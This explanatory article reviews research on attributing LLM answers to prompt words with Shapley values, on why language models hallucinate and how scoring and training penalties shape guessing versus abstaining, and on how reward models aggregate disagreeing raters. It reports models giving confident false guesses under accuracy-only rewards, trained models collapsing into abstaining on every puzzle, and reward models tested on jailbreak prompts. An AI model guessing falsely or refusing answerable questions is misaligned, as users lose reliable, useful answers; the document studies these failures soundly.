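The "word game" divides credit for the answer to a single question among the question's words. The flight question has 49 pieces, counting each price or travel time with its unit as one piece, and each line break as another. An underscore replaces each missing word. Because 49 pieces form more than 500 trillion subsets, Mohammadi drew 1,000 random orders and added the pieces one by one in each. This takes about 50,000 prompts per question.

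The main summary is the attribute share, the part of all credit that falls on the prices and travel times. To stop positive and negative credits from cancelling, it uses their absolute sizes:

q = Σ |φᵢ| over the four prices and times ÷ Σ |φᵢ| over all pieces

| Model | Median attribute share, 16 flight questions | Smallest log-odds margin for a plainly better flight |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 8.6% | 2.38 |
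| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19.1% | 4.88 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 26.3% | 14.91 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.7% | 24.10 |

The prices and times received less than half of the credit in every word game, including the hotel and smartphone games. With Muse Glimmer, the instruction to answer with a single letter received a median of 40.1 percent of the credit on the flight questions, far more than the descriptions of the flights.

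If all 49 pieces had equal credit, the four prices and times would hold 8.2 percent, and in three of the models they held well over that. Even a model with a low share can respond to the products, since every model picked the better flight with a probability above 0.9 in all ten questions that had one. The two columns of the table rise together, which suggests that the share tracks how strongly a model responds to the products, but four models are too few to establish this.

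A second table shows why Mohammadi reports two other numbers beside each credit. The first is the effect of adding the word to a prompt made up of underscores. The second is how much the full question's score would drop without the word. The table gives Muse Glimmer's results for the main flight question, with positive numbers favouring A.

| Piece | Shapley value | Effect when added alone | Effect in the full question |
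|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" (Flight A) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" (Flight A) | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (Flight B) | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" (Flight B) | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "B." (end of the instruction) | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |

In the last column, A's low price and B's high price favour A, and the travel times favour B, as one would expect of a sensible customer. The Shapley values are much smaller and get the sign of "$350" wrong, because they average over thousands of prompts in which a price appears among underscores, without the words that show what it is the price of. They give the four prices and times 11.2 percent of the credit for this answer. Adding up the effects in the full question instead, using the figures that Mohammadi lists for all 49 pieces, gives them about a quarter.

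### The word "only" in 1,024 wordings

In the original flight question, changing the price wording to "costs only $200" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Inserting four invisible characters produced exactly the same rise. A researcher who tested just the "only" wording would report a framing effect of the kind psychologists find in people, because "only" should make a price look smaller.

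Mohammadi then added the same "only" to each of the 1,024 wordings that the ten edits can produce. It raised the probability of the cheaper flight in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. The average effect was −0.01 log-odds. In the word game, the cue also seemed to take credit from the price it was meant to stress. The price's credit fell from 0.19 to 0.07.

Cues like this can have a reliable effect on models. With Gemma 4 31B, "only" lowered the probability of the cheaper flight in 1,021 of the 1,024 wordings, and with Gemma 4 12B it did so in 994. When the question swapped the two flights, so that the cheap one was B, "only" again lowered its probability in more than 1,000 wordings with each Gemma model. This is the opposite of the effect a marketer would intend. With Muse Glimmer, a different cue, "as much as" before the $350 price, lowered the probability of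 the cheaper flight in all 1,024 wordings. Repeating a test across many wordings can therefore confirm a surprising result as well as expose a fluke. The same precaution applies to strategic games, where a change of story can alter a model's play.

Descriptions of the customer had large effects too. Gemma 4 12B chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 0.915 when the prompt didn't describe the customer. Adding "You are a consumer" cut this to 0.562, although the sentence gives no information about the person's tastes. The sentence received only about 1 percent of the credit. It seems to have acted mainly by changing how the model responded to the rest of the prompt, and dividing credit among the parts of a prompt doesn't capture that kind of influence well.

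### How the claims changed after 2024

The paper first appeared in 2024 as *Wait, It's All Token Noise?* and later as *Explaining Large Language Models Decisions Using Shapley Values*. The later version's abstract defines token noise as the disproportionate influence of tokens that carry little information. It suggests that models and people may rely on fundamentally different processes, and it offers the method as a way to "mitigate apparent cognitive biases" by improving prompts. Mohammadi (2025) made a stronger claim in the dissertation *Human-AI Interaction in the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, writing that the effect reveals "fundamental differences from human cognition".

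The 2026 version claims less. Token noise now means only that a model's answer changes when the presentation of a question changes but the products stay the same. Mohammadi adds that the presentation is not an error, since every question needs one. He also notes that the audit cannot trace a response to a model's architecture, its training data or the way it splits text into tokens. The paper leaves comparisons with real customers to other studies. It no longer proposes a fix, because no wording tested made a model's answer independent of the wording.

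This retreat is justified, because calling an influence disproportionate requires knowing how much would be proportionate, and the Shapley value doesn't supply that standard. The words "A or B" carry no information about flights, but a model that ignored them could not answer in the required form. Readers may still meet the older claims in the survey by Sun and colleagues, who say the 2024 version showed that heavy weight on uninformative parts of a prompt is strongly correlated with incorrect answers. But in the 2026 experiments, the models chose the better flight every time there was one, even though most of the credit went to words other than the prices and times.

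### Getting by with fewer prompts

Fifty thousand prompts is a lot for one short question, and a prompt with several long documents would need far more. Two well-known methods reduce the number of prompts needed in different ways.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses a sample of word subsets. The program first gets the model's answer to the full prompt. It then leaves out each word in turn, adds a random selection of other subsets, and collects the answer to every shortened prompt. A subset's score is the similarity between its answer and the original one, based on which words the two texts contain, with more weight on rarer words. The program needs only text, so it works with any closed model.

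Its final step differs slightly from the Shapley formula. For each word, the published algorithm subtracts the average score of the subsets without the word from the average score of the subsets with it. If it used every subset, this would weight them all equally and give the Banzhaf value instead. Suppose that an answer appears only if a prompt contains word A and at least one of the words B and C. The Shapley value splits the credit 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The equal-weight rule gives 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to more than 1, and rescaling turns them into 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The ranking is the same here, but Shapley's theorem no longer applies to the numbers. At the setting that takes the least computation, the program only removes one word at a time, so the method ranks words by how much the answer changes without them.

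To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the inserted words received less credit than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 with TokenSHAP and 0.019 when they asked the language model Llama 3 to judge each word's importance. But assigning importance at random also produced a gap of 0.017, when it should produce none on average. About half of TokenSHAP's gap may therefore come from something other than the method.

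Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) designed TextGenSHAP for questions that a model answers from a set of documents. It first divides the credit among whole documents, then among the sentences and words of the important ones. If one document out of twenty supplies the answer, the method doesn't need to test every word of the other nineteen. Enouen and colleagues report that computing credits for individual tokens takes minutes instead of hours, and computing them for documents takes seconds. Part of this speed comes from changes to how the model generates text, including speculative decoding, in which a program drafts several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. Customers of a closed model cannot make these changes, but they can still work from large pieces of text to small ones.

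### When an interface returns only text

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* that TextGenSHAP also needs the probabilities of the model's output. Their method, MExGen, likewise goes from paragraphs or sentences down to phrases and words, but it can compare the answers numerically instead of using probabilities. One option measures how close two answers are in meaning, using a separate network that turns texts into lists of numbers. Another uses a separate model to check whether the original answer logically implies the new one. In tests on summaries and question answering, some of these text-only scores produced explanations close to those based on probabilities.

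The method used to compare answers matters, because two answers can share nearly all their words and still contradict each other. A method that counts words, as TokenSHAP does, gives "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" a high similarity score. A check for logical implication should distinguish them. Even a good similarity score shows only that a word in the prompt changed the answer, while the log-odds also show the direction of the change.

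Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with asking the model which parts of the prompt it used. They found that MExGen was better at identifying the passages whose removal changed the answer most, even when the model explaining itself was as capable as DeepSeek-V3.

For a question with two possible answers, an outsider can still estimate the log-odds by asking the question repeatedly and counting the answers. Mohammadi recommends this for closed models and warns that asking for a structured reply adds tokens to the prompt, which could also shift the answer. But taking a hundred samples for each of the 2,048 versions in the edit game would require 204,800 calls, and the word game would require about five million.

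In the edit game, when both answers are about equally likely, log-odds estimated from 100 samples have a standard error of 0.2, which would hide the effects of most edits. But each Shapley value averages over hundreds of comparisons, so with eleven players its standard error falls to about 0.04, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.3 but not one of 0.03. The problem is worse when one answer is much more likely than the other. If an answer's true probability is below one in a thousand, 100 samples will usually not contain it, and the estimated log-odds will be infinite. This method would have missed Gemma 4 31B's shift of 5.19 log-odds.

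*llmSHAP* (2025) points out that the Shapley value's guarantees may fail when a model samples its answers, because they assume that the same input always gives the same result. For example, a word with no influence should receive zero, but it can receive credit because the model happened to phrase two answers differently. Averaging over repeated answers reduces this error but requires more calls.

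Another difference is that Mohammadi's four models answered immediately, or nearly so, while the strongest closed models of late 2026 reason first, and users can't turn this off. A long run of reasoning might reduce the effect of a stray blank line or increase it, and the flight experiments can't show which.

### What the credits depend on

Shapley's theorem guarantees a unique division of credit only after someone has chosen the players, the replacement for missing words, and the scale for measuring the response. Mohammadi varied these choices for Qwen on the flight questions, where the median attribute share was 19.1 percent. Replacing missing words with nothing or with random tokens, or measuring probability instead of log-odds, kept the share between 16.4 and 24.6 percent. The choice of players made a much bigger difference. Joining each price or time to the words around it raised the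 share to 40.8 percent, and treating everything except the four prices and times as a single player raised it to 64.7 percent. Prices and times therefore earn a minority of the credit when the prompt is divided into words, but a majority under this last division, which is coarser but also reasonable.

The overall share also doesn't show how the credits of individual words changed. When Mohammadi deleted words instead of replacing them with underscores, only 556 of the 784 credits kept the same sign. Some of the reversals must be noise around zero, especially since the software's numerical error for Qwen reached 0.31 log-odds, so it would be unwise to base an argument on the sign of one small credit.

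Another objection to the word game is that it averages over prompts that nobody would write. A model has seen few questions made up mostly of underscores, so its responses to them may reveal little about how it processes ordinary English. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) addresses this by using a sentence's grammatical structure to limit which subsets of words it considers. One could also fill the gaps with likely words, but Mohammadi notes that calculating the right probabilities is impractical, and that a word could then get credit just for helping to predict another word that the model uses. The edit game avoids unnatural prompts because each version of its question is one that a researcher might have asked. However, someone still has to decide which edits preserve the meaning, which is why Mohammadi left out the change from "do you prefer" to "would you choose".

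The simplest reply is to print the removal effects beside the credits, as Mohammadi does. They come from prompts that the Shapley calculation can reuse, and they show what would have happened without each word, which readers are likely to want to know. In the edit games, the two measures mostly agree on which players matter, with median rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.87. In the word games, the correlations are only 0.46 to 0.62, so a high credit is a fairly poor guide to what deleting the word would do. Deleting each of the 49 pieces once takes 50 prompts and measures that effect directly. The Shapley value is worth the extra prompts when the aim is to divide a combined effect, or when several words carry the same information.

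Either way, the credits describe the response. They add up correctly for any function that turns a prompt into a number, including a random one, so their adding up is no evidence about how the model works. The words of a prompt have no options or aims, so calling them players adds no strategic explanation. Two networks that gave the same log-odds for every subset of the words would produce identical credits, even if one weighed price against time and the other had memorised the answers.

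## Why models guess when they do not know

A model that receives a question can give an answer or reply that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

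Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination. Kalai and three co-authors at OpenAI and Georgia Tech prove that a model that learns to imitate text during pretraining will produce some false statements, even if every statement in the text is true. They argue that later training fails to remove these errors because most tests of language models reward a lucky guess and give nothing for "I don't know". *Nature* published a later version of their paper in 2026, titled *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

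### Facts that appear only once

The theorem starts from an easier task than writing. A program sees a statement, such as a person's name with a birthday, and has to classify it as valid or as an error. Half of the statements come from the training text, which contains no errors, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this job if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

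rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassification) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total the training text gives them.

The bound comes from adding the rate at which the classifier accepts errors to the rate at which it rejects valid statements. The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted cannot exceed the probability that the model writes one of them. For the second rate, the training text produces rejected statements at most δ more often than the model does. Any rejected statement the model writes is either an error or one of at most |V| valid statements, each with a probability of 1/|E| or less.

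Birthdays are a hard case because nothing in a name reveals the date. For people missing from the training text, no classifier can beat a coin toss. To estimate how often such people will come up, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. If you remove one example from the training text at random, its fact disappears from the text only if it appeared exactly once. The share of facts that appear once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that a new question concerns a fact missing from the text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

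The exact theorem subtracts some corrections, the largest of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This is 0.12 for a million examples, which removes more than half of the 20 percent, but less than 0.015 for a hundred million.

A program that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a look-up table that gives this reply whenever it has no entry. The bound allows this because both imitate the training text badly, which makes δ large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could reduce its average penalty by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together. Later training does not have this effect and could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks the fact. The theorem therefore explains how false answers arise, but not why they remain in the models that customers use.

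### When a guess pays

Let p be the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its best answer being right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", answering scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering is therefore the best response however small p is, even when the model is guessing a birthday at random and has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

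Now let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t, so answering is worthwhile only then. For a model with a confidence of 0.6, the rule gives the following results.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Best response |
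|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. A penalty of 2 would lower the threshold to two thirds, so a model with a confidence of 0.7 would do better to answer.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gives the rule as it appears in the *Nature* version, which has no negative scores. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. With a confidence of 0.6 and a threshold t of 0.75, answering earns 0.6 on average and abstaining earns 0.75, so the best response is still to abstain.

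This is a decision problem, not a game, because only the test-taker makes a choice and the grader applies a fixed rule. Statisticians have known rules of this type since at least 1970, when C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should decline to classify an input.

### Ten benchmarks and a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks replies on a ten-point scale, but under its marking guide a fair answer containing a hallucination may still score higher than "I don't know".

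Changing the scoring rule can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns apply the formula above to the paper's figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, plain accuracy | Points per 100 questions, t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
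| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

The older o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would put the newer model ahead.

Kalai and colleagues propose what the *Nature* version calls open-rubric evaluation, in which testers keep the existing benchmarks but state the scoring rule, including the threshold, in every prompt. When the threshold is hidden, a cautious model scores best under one penalty and a bold model under another, so developers can keep disputing which penalty is fair. If the prompt states the threshold, a single model can adjust to it and may score best at every threshold. An outsider can check whether a closed model adjusts properly by comparing its right and wrong answers across thresholds, without access to its probabilities.

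For the *Nature* version, they tested this on four frontier models. They asked each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about abstaining, according to *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the code. Moon reports that all four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, as predicted, but still too rarely at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where each scored worse than a program that always abstains.

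### Developers competing for first place

Competition between developers creates a game with several players. OpenAI argues that accuracy-only scores dominate leaderboards, which motivates developers to build models that guess.

The payoffs in the table below are invented for illustration. Two developers each decide whether to train their model to guess or to abstain when it is unsure. First place on an accuracy leaderboard is worth 4, and a tie gives each developer 2. Training a model to abstain adds 1 to its developer's payoff, because customers can trust its answers more. Each cell gives Developer A's payoff first.

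| | B trains for guessing | B trains for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| A trains for guessing | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A trains for abstaining | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Guessing is the best response whatever the rival does. It earns a developer 4 instead of 3 if the rival trains for abstaining, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival trains for guessing. Both developers therefore train for guessing and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both trained for abstaining. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the leaderboard switched to a penalty that put the abstaining model first, a lone abstainer would earn 5 and a lone guesser 0, so abstaining would become the best response whatever the rival did.

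The dilemma exists only if customers' trust is worth less than 2, half the prize for first place. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few extra tests for hallucination will not change much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. In this game, that means the extra tests add to the reward for abstaining but leave it below 2. The release of gpt-5-thinking-mini is some evidence against a value below 2, since OpenAI accepted slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA in return for far fewer errors. But SimpleQA may count for little in the rankings that matter to the company. Settling the question would take data on why developers train models as they do, which they rarely publish.

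### GPT-4o and the option to abstain

The threshold rule assumes that a model has a usable measure of its own confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form. GPT-4o, a closed model that still returned token probabilities at the time, first had to choose among four answers and got 63.7 percent right. The researchers then added a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1 percent.

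The model's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would skip in the second far better than the questions' difficulty or subject did. At about 77 percent confidence, it was equally likely to answer or skip. This prompt advised the model to be careful, and another prompt might give a different figure.

Kumaran and colleagues had to divide GPT-4o's logits by 4.1 to get these confidence figures, because the raw probabilities were far too extreme. With two options, a raw probability of 99 percent becomes about 75 percent after this correction. A model that applied a threshold of 0.9 to its raw probabilities would still guess too often, so bad guesses do not necessarily mean that a model is failing to apply the threshold.

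They also tested the link between confidence and abstention directly in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, by adding a pattern to its internal activity. They derived the pattern by comparing questions on which the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with questions on which it favoured one only slightly. Pushing towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5 percent, and pushing towards high confidence cut it to 7.0 percent, so the pattern affects the decision. But because the pattern was built from the model's preference for answering over abstaining, it may capture some of that preference as well as confidence.

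In a final experiment, the prompt stated a confidence threshold from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious, which is the opposite of bluffing. According to the fitted formula, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about 1.8 times its confidence minus 98 points. At 80 percent confidence, for example, it abstained half the time when the threshold was only 46 percent. One reason may be that the prompt described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds more useful than giving up. Gemma's behaviour also depended on the prompt's wording. With GPT-4o's prompt, it hardly ever abstained at thresholds below 80 percent. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80 percent of the questions at a threshold of 100 percent. They used the paraphrase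 with the highest abstention rate.

### When the prompt states a penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found far less caution. They gave eleven frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in school mathematics, medicine and science, and warned them that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, answering improves a model's expected score only if it is more than 99 percent confident. The models still abstained on fewer than 1 percent of questions in most cases, while getting more than 10 percent wrong. With that penalty, a model that answers every question and gets 90 percent right loses an average of 9.1 points per question.

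Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. But overconfidence could produce the same results, because a model that assigns 99.5 percent confidence to every answer follows the prompt's rule correctly when it answers everything.

Moon's experiment helps separate these explanations by giving the model the probability that its answer is correct. The prompt showed the model its earlier answer, this probability and a threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the probability is 70 percent, a model that follows the rule should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.037. Overconfidence alone can't explain this low score, although some of the models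 still gave weight to their own view of the answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to the threshold, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers without help, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

The twelve small models reacted much more to the form of the prompt than to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although a model that followed the scoring rule and kept the same beliefs would not abstain less at a stricter threshold. A tester who saw only the jump to 91 percent might have concluded that the models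 were following the rule.

These results show that an abstention rate at a single threshold is poor evidence for the incentive account. They don't apply directly to frontier models, which abstained more at higher thresholds in the *Nature* experiment.

### Training with a penalty

Changing the reward during training tests the account more directly than a warning in the prompt. Companies often train models on problems with checkable answers, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, gave 0 for "I don't know", and varied only the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15 percent wrong. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2 percent, and the model abstained on about 60 percent of the hard puzzles but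 only 10 percent of the easy ones.

Repeating the experiment with a larger model and competition mathematics problems gave a similar but weaker pattern. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent and raised abstention from almost zero to 34 percent.

*TruthRL* (2025) describes how the usual reward removes abstention. The training method generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a wrong answer and an "I don't know" receive the same score, abstaining has no advantage over a wrong guess, and training reinforces guessing whenever a guess happens to be right. In the paper's experiments, a two-way reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while a three-way reward that ranked abstaining above being wrong preserved it. Models also seem to have been able to tell when they were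 likely to be wrong. After training with a related reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B abstained on 55 percent of the questions in one factual test, mostly those it would otherwise have got wrong.

These experiments are the best support for the incentive account, because only the payoff changed and behaviour changed as the theory predicts. But training doesn't always find the best response. With a penalty of 20 per error, Mohamadi and colleagues' model ended up abstaining on every puzzle and scored 0. Their model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 per puzzle when errors were penalised by 20, so a much better policy was attainable.

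*KARL* (2026) calls this failure an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores highest in those groups, so the model may stop answering before it learns to find right answers. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents a theory of such collapses as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

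A model trained with a fixed penalty also learns only one level of caution. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with varying penalties stated in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across separately trained models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports better control with a method for making one model follow a stated target.

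### Confident mistakes and the source of the reward

Models sometimes give false answers even when they seem to know the relevant facts. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists until a final fact ruled one of them out. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models answered wrongly between 2.5 and 37.2 percent of the time when they had to reply with just a name. In many of these cases, the same model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

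Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to associations so common in the training text that they outweigh the decisive detail. In one of their examples, the question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because the text often links short distances with walking, even though the car has to get there too. Another possible explanation is a misspecified belief, which is drawn from a set of possible descriptions of the world that leaves out the true one.

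Kalai and colleagues recognise that some errors come from a poor model rather than a missing fact. They note that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, counted them correctly. Their scoring rule would help with such errors only if the model had low confidence in its wrong answers. The scientist test forced models to choose between two names, so it cannot show whether a penalty would have led them to abstain.

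It is also unclear whether leaderboards shape training. Kalai and colleagues surveyed benchmarks, not the decisions of the people who train models, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The training experiments support a more direct explanation, that models learn to guess because the reward treats a wrong answer and an abstention alike. This would still happen without leaderboards, and new scoring rules for benchmarks would prevent it only if developers also used them in training. Outsiders can see a closed model guess, but they can't see the reward it was trained on. The pressure to guess may also come from training on human preferences rather than from tests with right and wrong answers, since, as Mohamadi and colleagues point out, such training can treat "I don't know" as unhelpful.

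## Whose preferences a model learns from human ratings

Companies can test whether a factual answer is correct, but they rely on raters to say which of two condolence letters or pieces of career advice is better, and raters disagree. The usual training procedure fits one reward model to all the ratings together, and every user gets a language model trained on its scores. How the disagreements are resolved therefore depends on the formula used to fit the reward model, and the result sometimes favours an answer even though most raters would prefer another.

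Social choice theory studies rules that turn many people's rankings into one ranking or one winner. Social choice theorists usually take people's preferences as given and compare the rules, while game theorists usually work out what players will do under given rules. The two fields overlap when voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, because voting then becomes a move in a game.

### Fitting one reward to many raters

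Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This is the softmax formula with two options and a temperature of 1. If both answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73 percent. A company fits the model by choosing the rewards that minimise the same average penalty as in pretraining, with each rater's actual choice in place of the next token.

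Suppose that 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But if the company samples the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives B the highest reward, at 0.31, compared with 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

| Comparison | Share of raters | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
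| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model predicts single pairs poorly but matches each answer's average win rate exactly. B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and 100 percent of those with C, an average of 70 percent. The model predicts 58 and 82 percent, which also average 70. A's average is 60 percent in both columns. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this property to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. It holds whenever the model can assign any reward to each answer, and it ensures that the rewards rank the answers by their average win rates.

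Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. In the example, a hundred raters would give B 140 points, A 120 and C 40.

There is a case for B, since no rater ranks it last, whereas 40 percent rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those backed by a narrower majority, and its critics object that this rewards blandness.

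The result also depends on which answers the raters see. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40, so including C changes which of the other two comes first, even though nobody likes C best. Companies usually sample the answers from a language model. If that model produces C less than a fifth of the time, and A and B equally often otherwise, A comes first. Adding rewordings of C helps B, because B beats each of them easily.

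The last stage of training can magnify a small lead. In the idealised case, the trained model writes each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If the three answers start out equally likely, B has a 51 percent chance and A has 38 percent at β = 1, while B's chance rises to 95 percent at β = 10.

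### What the ratings leave out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the Borda result for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and the instructions the rater received.

They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' ratings. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose that mentioning the grant reduces the benefit of an answer by 1 unit for the 80 percent of customers who don't need it and adds 20 units for everyone else. Mentioning it then adds 3.2 units per customer on average, but an answer that mentions it loses 80 percent of comparisons with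 one that doesn't.

The Borda ranking and the ranking by average benefit agree if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average-benefit ranking from comparisons, however many it has, because an 80–20 split looks the same whether the 20 percent care a little or a great deal.

The researchers also trained reward models on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness ratings preferred the harmful answer 52.4 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1 percent for the model trained on both. Many ways of pooling the two sets would give a figure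 in between, so the experiment shows that pooling matters, but not that it follows the Borda count. A model that estimated a range of rewards for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range, cut the rate to 13.4 percent.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical user" and ask how badly real users can fare when a model serves this user. They assume each rater follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a sharpness s. At s = 5, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99 percent of the time. For large s, the best available answer can have an average utility at least about s times that of the Borda winner. If each rater makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a ratio below about s/2. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

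### When everyone agrees and the reward model does not

So far the reward model has been free to score each answer separately. A real one has to score answers it has never seen, so it computes rewards from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and each rater's own ranking also comes from such a sum. They test it against two axioms, or basic requirements for a voting rule:

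- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one answer to another, the reward model ranks it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, it does.

In the worked example, the majority ranking is A, B, C on every pair, but the fitted model puts B first, which violates the majority axiom. The model does rank B above C, as every rater does, and the Borda count always preserves such unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues prove that with weighted sums, standard fitting can violate both axioms, even when it has every rater's complete ranking. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry penalty and any other penalty function that can fall below its value at a tie and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing.

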